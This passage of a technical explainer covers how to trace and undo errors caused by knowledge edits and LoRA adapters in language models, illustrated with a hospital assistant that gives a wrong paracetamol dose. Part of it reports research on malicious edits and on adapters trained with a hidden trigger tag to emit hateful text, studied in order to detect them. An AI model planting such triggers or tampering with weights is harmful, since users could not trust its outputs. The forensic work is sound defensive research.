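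Youssef and colleagues also propose a way to undo an edit, which needs no training. It uses the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}$$

The numbers σ, called singular values, give the size of each piece, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix that has to be strong to override the old answer, so it should show up among the largest pieces. The method deletes the top k pieces.

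On GPT2-XL the largest piece was almost a copy of the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). On GPT-J the figure was 0.77. On Llama 3 it was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Deleting one piece restored the old answer for 87% of edits on GPT2-XL but for only 5% on Llama 3, which needed about 15 deletions to reach its best result. The table compares tracing and removal for single ROME edits:

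| Model | Inserted answer named | Inserted answer named, new kinds of fact | Old answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

"Restored" means the next token matched the unedited model's. The last column uses the best number of deletions for each model, which an investigator could not identify without the old answers. This matters little for ROME, because deleting 15 pieces came within about a percentage point of the best result on every model. The deletions also did little other damage, as repaired versions of Llama 3 did as well as the edited ones on six general language tasks.

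The method removes the inserted answer more reliably than it restores the original one. After it removed 15 pieces, GPT2-XL still gave the inserted answer in 1% of cases, Llama 3 in 6% and Qwen2.5 in 25%. In one case, Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. In a Llama 3 case, an edit had changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and the repaired model answered the United States.

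The hospital can use this as a rough ablation. If deleting the top pieces changes the dose from 8,000 to 4,000 milligrams, while answers about other drugs stay the same, an edit probably caused the error. If the dose stays at 8,000, the conclusion depends on the model. On GPT2-XL an edit would rarely survive the deletion, so the error more likely came from the base model. On Qwen2.5 an edit survives a quarter of the time, so an unchanged dose is only weak evidence against an edit.

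The same procedure can help to show whether a model has been edited at all. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model produced for each of 100 unrelated passages. Edited versions of GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited version. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36, so someone with one suspect model and nothing to compare it with would struggle to tell whether it had been edited.

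The main experiments all use one edit at a time. In their appendices, Youssef and colleagues tried the removal method after 1,000 edits, written in a single batch or in ten batches of 100. For MEMIT, the best settings restored 47 to 67% of old answers after one batch and 49 to 81% after ten, depending on the model. For AlphaEdit, they restored 81% on GPT2-XL and a little over 60% on Llama 3, whether the edits were written in one batch or ten. These edits were no longer in the top few pieces, and some settings required more than 1,000 deletions.

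This is a decent result for removal but helps little with attribution, because the method removes the good edits along with the bad. It can show that the edits as a group caused the wrong dose, but not which of the thousand was responsible, and EditScope has been tested only on single edits.

### One mask for many edits

The removal method works on many different facts, which suggests that edits have something in common besides their size. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for this common feature by training a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits. The mask is a grid that marks each weight in the edited matrix with a one to keep it or a zero to delete it. They trained it to make the model prefer the original answer, while deleting few weights and changing other outputs as little as possible.

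On GPT-2 XL, a mask that deleted 10% of the matrix made the model prefer the original answer for 83% of the edits used in training and 82% of 1,700 new ones. The success rate on new edits was 79% on Llama 3.2 and 68% on Qwen2.5. For new MEMIT edits, it was between 70% and 78% on the three models. Holmov and colleagues also tested the mask on kinds of fact absent from its training data, and it worked for 77% of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2.

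The mask's success on new edits matters because a mask trained on the old answer to one question can't contain the old answer to another. The second answer must still have been in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than erase them.

On GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer contribute about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally contributes to the true one. The proposed explanation is that the attention parts of later layers give this signal too much weight, so it overrides the original fact. The feed-forward parts of those layers behave much as before. With the mask in place, the excess attention disappears. Llama 3.2 shows a similar pattern, though the extra attention comes later in the model.

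In a further test, the researchers kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, and the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They describe the masked weights as necessary for editing, which is a little too strong, because more than a third of the edits still worked without them. The evidence is better for the claim that the old fact survives than for the claim that there is only one way to suppress it.

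If edits suppress old facts, the hospital has a better chance of recovering the correct dose from a tampered model. But because nearly all edits share the same mark, the mask, like the deletion of singular pieces, can help show whether an error came from an edit but not which edit caused it. The mask also requires thousands of practice edits with known original answers.

### How edits interfere

Edits are harder to separate when a matrix contains many of them. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the ROME formula to work out what happens when a later question reaches a matrix that already contains several edits.

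Let W₀ be the original matrix, and let edit i have key kᵢ and value vᵢ. When the editor makes edit i, the matrix is Wᵢ₋₁, and the output has to change by

$$\delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$$

Now suppose a question produces some other key k. Multiplying the update for edit i by k gives δᵢ times a single number:

$$p(k_i, k) = \frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}$$

This number measures how much the two keys overlap, after an adjustment for how common each direction is in ordinary text. It equals 1 when the keys are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common. Adding up all the edits gives the full output:

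$$W_n k = W_0 k + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k)\,\delta_i$$

Each term in the sum is interference from one edit in the answer to a question that may be unrelated. An edit about paracetamol leaves the answer about ibuprofen unchanged only if their keys don't overlap. Interference affects earlier edits more than later ones, because each new edit can disturb all those before it, while the most recent edit always gives exactly the value its editor intended.

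Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between 128 facts in 11 models. They found some overlap in every layer of every model, though it was close to zero for most pairs and strong for only a few. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00. If someone edits that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language, the model also gives French for Bukovsky. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 had the same overlap, although different companies make them. A hospital using an edited model should therefore be wary of drugs with similar names. The strongest overlaps differ from layer to layer, so checking one layer doesn't rule out strong overlaps in the others.

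Larger models in the same family had less overlap, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Editing methods have also become more durable. Hu and colleagues describe models that became unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits with ROME or MEMIT. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 20,000 consecutive edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With existing methods, the model's general knowledge and earlier edits began to decline significantly after about 5,000 edits.

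If the hospital has stored every update, it can calculate each edit's term in the sum for the nurse's question and see which is largest. This breakdown is exact within one matrix and for a fixed key. It is no longer exact beyond that matrix, because later layers don't simply add up their inputs. With MEMIT, an edit in one layer also changes the keys that reach the next layer.

### Subtracting one of two edits

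Even within one matrix, the terms don't show what would have happened without a given edit. In a small example, W starts at 0 and C is the identity matrix, so C drops out of the formula. Two keys of length 1 have an overlap, k₁ᵀk₂, of 0.6.

The first edit writes v₁ for k₁, which gives W₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ. With this matrix, the key k₂ already returns 0.6v₁, because of the overlap. The second edit has to make k₂ return v₂, so it adds only the difference:

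$$W_2 = v_1k_1^{\top} + (v_2 - 0.6\,v_1)\,k_2^{\top}$$

The output for k₁ is now v₁ + 0.6(v₂ − 0.6v₁) = 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂. The second edit has weakened the first and mixed v₂ into the output.

Suppose the hospital decides that the first edit was a mistake. It has stored the update v₁k₁ᵀ and subtracts it. What remains is (v₂ − 0.6v₁)k₂ᵀ, which is different from the matrix it would have had if nobody had made the first edit:

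| State of the matrix | Output for k₁ | Output for k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | v₁ | 0.6v₁ |
| After both edits | 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂ | v₂ |
| First update subtracted | 0.6v₂ − 0.36v₁ | v₂ − 0.6v₁ |
| First edit never made | 0.6v₂ | v₂ |

Subtracting the first update should remove its effect, but it leaves −0.36v₁ in the output for k₁. It also damages the second edit, which had worked perfectly. The editor had calculated the second update to compensate for the first, and that compensation remains after the first is subtracted.

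This is the smallest case in which removing an addition now differs from never having made it. The difference matters for assigning blame as well as for repair. If subtracting the first update makes the answer for k₂ wrong, an investigator might mistakenly blame the second edit.

The reliable way to remove an unwanted edit is to restore the matrix from before it and redo the later edits in order. The hospital would need that matrix and a list of the edit requests, and could not use stored updates instead. For ROME, it would also have to search for each value again, because the search depends on the state of the model at the time of the edit. Removing the tenth of a thousand edits would mean redoing the 990 that followed.

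### Damage that belongs to no single edit

Interference can also harm an ability that none of the edits targeted. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) studies how a model chooses between its own memory and a document in the prompt. The hospital's assistant has to make the same kind of choice between its memory and the ward notes.

Anand made 1,000 edits in sequence to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and then tested it on 174 facts about subjects that no edit had mentioned. For each question q, the model received a passage c. Some passages agreed with the model's own answer, while others contradicted it, truthfully or falsely. The measure compares the log-probabilities of the two possible answers:

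$$M(q, c) = \log P(\text{other answer} \mid q, c) - \log P(\text{remembered answer} \mid q, c)$$

For a model with good judgement, M should be large in one direction for some cases and in the other direction for others. After the edits, the values bunched together. For false passages, their spread fell by 36% with a gently trained LoRA adapter and by 38% with MEMIT. The model had become worse at telling situations apart. This loss was about the same for both methods, although the LoRA edits mostly made the model more stubborn and the MEMIT edits mostly made it more credulous.

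The model's confidence also became a less reliable sign that it was right. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. This increase would worry a hospital most, because a common safeguard is to let the assistant answer only when it is confident.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model with the LoRA edits scored 62.75%, the same as before, while the MEMIT version fell slightly, to 60.5%. The LoRA edits did cause other damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 9.8 to 29.0. But general damage doesn't explain the loss of judgement. When Anand added random changes severe enough to lower the exam score to 37%, judgement declined less than it did after either kind of editing.

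The damage also affected answers based on retrieved documents. For each question, Anand gave every version the same three documents: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59% to 45% with MEMIT and to 47% with LoRA. Real searches rarely return such a bad mixture, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about daily use.

Anand then tried to locate the damage in the five layers that MEMIT had changed. Applying the changes to all five layers reduced the spread by 38%, and applying them to any four reduced it by 15 to 21%. Applying the change to any one layer alone moved the spread by at most 3%, so testing the layers one at a time would have missed the damage.

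The same problem very likely applies to individual edits, although Anand did not remove any individually. The tested facts had no subject in common with the edits, so a fact's subject cannot show which edit caused an error. One edit in a thousand can contribute only a little, and how much it contributes depends on the other edits and their order. When Anand made the same 1,000 LoRA edits to a Mistral model in three different orders, the increase in the main error measure ranged from 0.047 to 0.149. A leave-one-out test would therefore probably give each edit an effect near zero, although the edits together clearly caused the damage. Shapley values could divide the blame, but with a thousand tiny shares, the hospital still would not know which edits to remove. It would do better to treat the whole set of edits as one component, return to the unedited model, and keep the corrections elsewhere,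 such as in a separate memory.

This kind of damage can also mislead an investigation of the memory. If a thousand edits on other subjects have led the assistant to accept a false ward note, deleting the note still corrects the answer, so the note may look like the only cause. Running the unedited model with the same note would show that the error also required the edits.

In three of Anand's five pairings of model and method, the model's exam score fell to the level of guessing after 1,000 edits, even though the edits still tested as fully successful. A team that checks only whether its edits worked would miss this damage. Anand used the published settings, except for a smaller text sample for estimating C, which may have contributed to the failures of MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

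### Facts that should have changed too

An edit can also cause errors by changing too little. If a footballer moves to a club abroad, his league and country of residence should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects. It tests ROME, MEMIT and MEND on several kinds, including logical consequences, questions that combine the new fact with another, and other names for the same subject. It also checks whether facts that should stay the same do.

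For fairness, the test included only edits that had succeeded and questions whose component facts the model already knew. Average accuracy still ranged from 38 to 66%. The methods did well on questions that used other names for a subject but poorly on logical consequences, especially for famous subjects. On GPT-J, ROME got 54% of the logical questions right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Putting the new fact into the prompt worked better, by 29 percentage points on average for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. These are old models, and larger ones did better with ROME, so the figures may overstate the problem today.

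Holmov and colleagues offer suppression as an explanation. If the edit leaves the old fact in the model and only suppresses it for certain questions, other questions can still retrieve it. This explanation fits the results, although the researchers did not test it directly on ripple effects.

The counterfactual definition of a cause doesn't fit such errors well. Suppose the hospital edits its assistant to lower the daily paracetamol limit from 4,000 to 3,000 milligrams. The assistant now gives 3,000 when asked for the limit, but it still says that a patient may take eight 500-milligram tablets a day. Removing the edit doesn't change the answer about tablets, so ablation finds that the edit had no effect on it. That finding is correct, but the edit still failed to update a related answer. The useful comparison is with a model whose related answers all reflect the new limit, but no such model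 exists to test.

Other ripple errors appear only after the edit. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA. The model kept its old answer in about a fifth of them, gave no real answer (for instance, "unknown") in 45%, and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in about a third. In the last two groups, removing the edit should reveal its part in the error. But an investigator first has to think of removing that edit, and the wrong answer may not resemble anything in it.

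### What later fine-tuning does to edits

A hospital might edit its assistant in March and fine-tune it in June to write better letters. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested what happens to edits in such cases, using 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table gives the success rate of 1,000 edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts:

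| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

Fine-tuning usually weakens edits, but it's hard to predict by how much. The hospital can't assume that fine-tuning will preserve its own corrections or remove an attacker's edits.

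Individual cases are more troubling for attribution than the averages, because the old answer doesn't always come back when fine-tuning erases an edit. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London, which neither the original model nor the edit would have produced, so a search of the edit log for "London" would find nothing. Cheng and colleagues observe that models often fall back on a more common word of the same type.

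Fine-tuning can also make a failed edit take effect. One edit was supposed to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model at first answered "United States", but after fine-tuning on unrelated material it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that another edit in the same batch had been blocking this one, and that fine-tuning removed the block. A faulty edit in the hospital's model could likewise have no visible effect and pass every test in March, then start producing a wrong dose after fine-tuning in June. Undoing the fine-tuning would correct the dose, but the error also depends on the edit. An investigator who tested only the most recent change would blame the fine-tuning data, which might contain nothing about drugs.

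Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned only unedited layers of a Llama 2 model with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. The edits' success rate fell from 100% to 60%, although they had expected the edits to survive if the edited layers were left alone. The rate fell less, to 91%, when they fine-tuned every layer, and slightly more, to 58%, when they fine-tuned only the edited layers.

In that experiment, about 40% of the edits had stopped working even though the matrices that held them had not changed. An edit supplies a value that produces the right answer only in combination with the surrounding layers. An investigator who finds an intact edit in the weights therefore still has to remove it and ask the model the question again before attributing the error to it.

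## When several adapters are loaded, which one caused the output?

An operator can find which adapter caused an error by switching the adapters on and off in different combinations and measuring the error rate each time. With two or three separate adapters, this takes only a handful of tests. Switching off one adapter at a time takes fewer tests but can miss an adapter that caused the error, because adapters change one another's effects. Testing every combination takes a lot of computation at around ten adapters, and the less demanding methods that researchers have tried mostly fail.

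Suppose the hospital's assistant runs with two adapters, one for writing discharge letters and one for explaining treatment to patients in plain language. With both loaded, it starts to state the wrong dose of paracetamol.

### Weights add up, but effects don't

With two adapters loaded, each adapted matrix becomes

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

When an activation h enters this matrix, the output is Wh + B₁A₁h + B₂A₂h. Within one layer, adding the adapters' weights gives the same result as adding their outputs, as *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) points out. At this point, each adapter's share of the output can be calculated exactly.

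The shares stop being separate at the next step, because a transformer passes these outputs through functions that aren't linear. The activation function ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the base model supplies −3 and each of two adapters adds 2, the sum with one adapter is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. With both adapters the sum is 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so neither adapter has an effect here without the other.

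One adapter can also reduce the effect of another through softmax, which the attention part uses to turn the scores of positions into shares that sum to one. If two positions have equal scores, each gets 50%. An adapter that adds 2 to the first score raises its share to 88%, but a second adapter that adds another 2 raises it only to 98%. Normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size, can have a similar effect, since a large change from one adapter shrinks the relative size of a change from another. Because adapters usually act in many layers, the first adapter's changes in an early layer also alter the second adapter's input in a later one.

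Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) measured such combinations in *Audit Before You Merge*. They merged public adapters into a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. A mathematics adapter alone raised the score by 2.9 percentage points, and a general language adapter alone lowered it by 13.3. If the effects simply added, the two together would have lowered the score by 10.4 points, but they lowered it by 5.1. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap is only suggestive.

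On a Llama model with four adapters, the separate effects sum to a loss of 10.6 points, close to the merged model's loss of 10.5 in one run and 9.2 in another. This match may be a coincidence, because when Aharon and colleagues merged the same four adapters at half strength, the model lost only 0.2 points, compared with about 5 if the loss were proportional to strength.

### Two adapters and one wrong dose

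Suppose the hospital asks about the dose many times and finds error rates of 0 with neither adapter, 0.05 with either one alone, and 0.80 with both. Adding either the letter adapter or the plain-language adapter to the base model raises the error rate by 0.05, while removing either one from the full system lowers it by 0.75. The effects of adding each adapter sum to 0.10, which explains only part of the 0.80 error rate, while the effects of removing each one sum to 1.50, which exceeds it.

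The Shapley value resolves this by averaging over the orders in which someone could load the adapters. If the letter adapter comes first, it adds 0.05. If it comes second, it adds 0.75. The average is 0.40, and the other adapter also gets 0.40, so the two shares add up to 0.80. For n adapters, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

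Here v(S) is the error rate with only the adapters in S loaded, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out adapter i. The fraction is the share of loading orders in which exactly the adapters in S come before i.

*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to divide credit among language models working together, lists four conditions and says only this formula satisfies all of them. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes anything gets nothing, and a member's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. For the two Mistral adapters, the formula gives the mathematics adapter +5.55 points and the general one −10.65, which add up to the measured −5.1.

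Now suppose that the adapters are redundant causes: either one alone gives the wrong dose 80% of the time, and so do both together. Removing one at a time would clear both, but the Shapley value is again 0.40 each:

| | Harmful mainly together | Each harmful alone |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate with either one | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Error rate with both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
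| Effect of adding one to the base model | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Effect of removing one from the pair | 0.75 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Interaction | +0.70 | −0.80 |

The last row is the error rate with both adapters, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. It would be zero if the two adapters' effects were additive.

In the first case, the hospital can bring the error rate down to 0.05 by removing either adapter, but in the second it has to remove both. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from them alone whether removing one adapter is enough. The investigator should also report the error rate for every combination of adapters.

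The first case is also hard to catch in advance, because a team that tests each adapter alone would see an error rate of only 5%. *LoRango* (2026) shows that image-model adapters that are harmless alone can produce harmful output together. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) describes earlier work in which merging even ordinary skills, such as mathematics or coding, into a safety-trained language model made it less safe.

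### The cost of testing every combination

Two adapters can be combined in four ways, including using neither, and ten can be combined in 1,024 ways. If the hospital asks its question 100 times for each combination, ten adapters require 102,400 answers. This is practical for a short question about a dose, but much less so for an agent that works for an hour on each task.

Many systems load fewer adapters than that. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that 77.7% of requests to one image service used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used several. The most any request used was six, which gives 64 combinations. Most requests to a service like that one don't require choosing between adapters to explain the output.

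With ten adapters, an investigator could start with 22 tests: no adapters, all ten, each one alone, and all but each one. Testing each adapter alone finds any that can cause the error by itself, and removing each one in turn finds any that the error requires. Both kinds of test can miss the cause, though. Suppose adapters A and B cause the error together, and so do C and D. No single adapter causes it, and removing any one adapter leaves at least one pair intact, so the error remains.

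Sampling can find such cases without testing all combinations. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) treats the adapters in a model's layers as players in a game and estimates their Shapley values from random subsets. For the hospital, thirty random loading orders of ten adapters would need at most 272 combinations. If two adapters cause an error together, each is loaded after the other in about half of the orders, so thirty orders would almost certainly reveal the effect.

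Investigators would save more work if they could tell from the adapters' files which ones were likely to interfere. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tested this with 200 pairs of language-model adapters, each adapter trained on one document. Neither the difference in meaning between the documents nor the distance between the adapters' weights predicted how much accuracy changed after a merge (the correlations were at most 0.016 in size). But pairs from the same subject area lost 2.6 points of accuracy, compared with 0.5 for pairs from different areas, which is a weak reason to test related adapters first.

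*PermDoRA* (2026) also found little evidence that overlap between the adapters' weight directions explains their interference. Key overlap predicts interference between weight edits in a single matrix, but adapters act through many layers, and no comparably simple measure seems to work for them.

Testing only pairs can also miss larger combined effects. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), a study of vision models, notes that small effects between pairs may add up to a large one when many adapters are present.

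### Four shortcuts that failed

In *Four Failed Experiments in LoRA Attribution* (2026), Cao tried to trace an image generator's outputs to its adapters with less computation than full ablation requires. The generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in many steps until an image appears. Cao used three adapters, one each for a sketch style, Pokémon characters and backpacks.

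The first idea was to save and reuse the early layers' activations, on the assumption that adapters mainly affect later layers. These activations could not be reused because the adapters changed them from the start. When Cao generated ten images under four configurations, the relative variation in activations was already 60.9% in the first block of layers and reached 94.1% deeper in the network.

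Next, Cao tried to split the combined activations into a part for each adapter. Cao used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a short list of features, trained on 2,500 activations from the base model. Cao recorded the features with each adapter alone and with all three together, then looked for the weighted sum of the single-adapter changes that best matched the combined change. The true strengths were 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, but the estimates were 0.73, 0.14 and 0.05. The sketch style dominated, and the estimates for the two weaker adapters were 65% and 75% too low. Cao attributes this to the softmax in the attention layers, which lets a strong adapter suppress weaker ones. Even correct strengths would not have shown which adapter caused the output, since an adapter at low strength can still have a large effect.

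The third method used gradients. Cao drew 99 boxes around objects in 30 images and computed which adapter's weights most influenced the contents of each box. Every adapter got about a third of the credit everywhere, and the method never identified the Pokémon adapter as the main cause in a Pokémon box. Cao's best guess is that the information about location is lost as the gradients pass back through the network, because each adapter's weights act on the whole image.

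The last shortcut was to remove an adapter partway through generation. Cao worked backwards from a finished image to an intermediate, noisy version, switched off one adapter, and ran ten more steps. Across 20 prompts, this picked the same main adapter as a full rerun only 3.75% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using more steps made the match worse. By that stage, all the adapters had together shaped the image's layout, and switching one off couldn't undo it. Similarly, if an investigator deletes a false note after an agent has acted on it, the note's earlier effects remain.

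This is one person's small study of an old image model, with three adapters and no repeated trials to show how much the numbers vary. Cao concludes that removing one adapter and running the whole generation again is the only accurate method. The experiments can't show this, because Cao used that method as the standard for judging the last shortcut and never compared it with tests of all the combinations. Removing one adapter at a time also fails when each adapter is harmful on its own.

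No published study seems to test all four shortcuts on language models. The nearest comparison is a low-compute test by Aharon and colleagues, which missed an adapter they already knew was harmful.

### An adapter made for a different base model

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, and it may have a quite different effect when added to another model, even a closely related one. Aharon and colleagues proposed two checks before merging a public adapter. Its settings file should name the exact base model, and its total change to the weights should be large enough to matter. They measured this change as the square root of the sum of squares of all the numbers in the BA products, and required it to exceed 1.

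They applied these checks to 80 public adapters found by searching for two base models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. Only six (7.5%) passed. Eighteen would not load. Of the 62 that did, 41 listed a different base model and 11 made almost no change.

None of the 40 Mistral adapters passed, mainly because most were for version 0.1 or 0.2, where they may work well. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the adapters that failed were broken, but a user who relied on the search results would often have loaded an adapter for the wrong model.

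To see what such an adapter can do, Aharon and colleagues took four adapters that had passed both checks and added two that had failed. One of the two was nearly empty. The other came from a page that described it as suitable for Llama 3.1, although its settings file named Llama 3. The table shows the scores on the school mathematics problems:

| Adapters merged into Llama 3.1 | Score |
|---|---|
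| None | 70.7% |
| Four that passed | 61.5% |
| Four that passed, plus the nearly empty one | 61.2% |
| Four that passed, plus the wrong-base one | 38.1% |
| Four that passed, plus both | 36.7% |
| Two that passed, plus both | 49.1% |

The last row shows the set the researchers originally planned to use. It scored 12.4 points lower than the four checked adapters, and the researchers attribute essentially all of this difference to the wrong-base adapter. The evidence for this is good, since adding the nearly empty adapter separately changed almost nothing.

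But the size of the damage depended on which other adapters were loaded. Adding the wrong-base adapter to all four checked adapters lowered the score by 23.4 points, about twice the 12.4-point difference. The remaining two adapters, for coding and medicine, had each changed the score by only about two points when used alone.

This adapter is also only part of the cause. Its maker trained it for Llama 3, and the error would not have occurred without someone's decision to use it with Llama 3.1. The hospital can fix the problem by removing the adapter, but it should also find out why nobody checked the settings file.

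Aharon and colleagues then tried a quick behavioural test. They gave the model ten short prompts, with and without each adapter, and compared its predictions for the next token. The nearly empty adapter was easy to spot because the predictions did not change. The wrong-base adapter looked normal because it changed the predictions by 0.10 on the KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, which was within the range of 0.01 to 0.42 for the four checked adapters. Its damage appeared only when the model had to solve whole mathematics problems. An investigator should therefore test adapters on the kind of task that failed, as general prompts may not reveal the faulty adapter.

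### The parts of an adapter have no fixed meaning

After finding the responsible adapter, an investigator may want to know which part of it did the damage. A LoRA of rank 8 seems to offer eight natural parts, since BA is the sum of eight pieces, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. But these pieces depend on an arbitrary choice. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

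The adapter with factors BR and R⁻¹A makes exactly the same change to the model, but its pieces are different. Here are two ways to split the same rank-2 change:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two versions of the adapter give identical answers, but deleting "piece 2" has a different effect in each. If the matrix R had a 100 in place of one of its ones, the pieces would contain entries of 100 and −100 that cancel out. Deleting one piece would then cause severe damage, but that damage would not be evidence of what the adapter learned.

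Scores based on gradients have the same weakness. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that rescaling pairs of factors can make these scores rank a model's components in any order, as long as the components' gradients aren't zero, without changing any output. Kim also rescaled the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) of a small text classifier, which left its predictions unchanged, and then removed the 22 lowest-scoring heads from both the original and the rescaled model. Four of the 22 removed heads differed between the two models, and after the removal one model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%.

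Whole adapters don't have this problem because every version has the same product BA, which is a good reason to treat the adapter as the unit of blame. An investigator can also split BA by singular value decomposition, which gives the same pieces for every version as long as no two singular values are equal. However, those pieces may not be meaningful.

Another solution is to train the adapter differently. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, changed LoRA so that only the few most active components work on each token. This removes nearly all the freedom to rewrite the factors. Only the order of the components and their overall scale can still vary. They trained three small models to produce a hateful sentence whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt, then searched for the components responsible.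 Switching those off removed the behaviour on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the tag. With ordinary LoRA, the search identified half or more of the adapter as responsible.

Masiak and colleagues also tested the search on a planted cause. They let the tagged examples train only certain components, and the search mostly found components from that set. The method works only for adapters trained this way, and the investigator needs prompts that trigger the bad behaviour.

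### Merged and separate copies can disagree

In exact arithmetic, a model gives the same outputs whether an adapter is merged into its weights or kept separate. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in practice in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using adapters they had trained to make two language models less likely to follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. They ran 51 of these adapters both merged and separate on 3,406 prompts. They decided in advance to trust the merged results only if at least 99% of the answers agreed and three overall rates differed by no more than two percentage points.

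Only three adapters met this standard. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, so in the worst case about 260 prompts got different answers. Most of the overall rates changed little, so an ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem. The hospital's assistant might score the same before and after a merge even though its answer about paracetamol changed.

The main reason is probably rounding. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a small change can disappear. If a format could store only multiples of 10, 1,000 + 3 would round to 1,000, and 1,000 + 6 would round to 1,010. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss for an adapter merged into a 120-billion-parameter model. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the merged change was 34% as large as the trained one. In a compressed release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit numbers,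 it was 7% as large.

Rounding affects the changes unevenly. In the BF16 version, it erased all but the 2.6% of individual changes that were big enough to reach the nearest rounding threshold, and those weights moved by a full step. The cosine similarity between the surviving change and the trained one was only about 0.26. A standard adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benefit when the researchers merged it. These adapters were unusually small by design, and larger ones keep more of their effect. Other comparisons found differences ranging from a slight change in perplexity for a Llama model in *BYOD* (2026) to a visibly different scene from a video generator in *Sol-H3* (2026).

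Rounding can also make adapters interact before the model processes any text. In the example with multiples of 10, two adapters that each add 3 have no effect if someone merges and rounds them one at a time, but if someone adds them together first, the total of 6 moves the weight to 1,010. The stored weights may therefore depend on how the operator merged the adapters.

The merging method matters even without rounding. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) shows how to combine several adapters exactly by stacking their factors into a single, larger adapter. Averaging the A and B matrices separately instead creates products such as B₁A₂, which come from neither adapter. If the hospital had combined its adapters this way, the wrong dose might come from a term that didn't exist before the merge.

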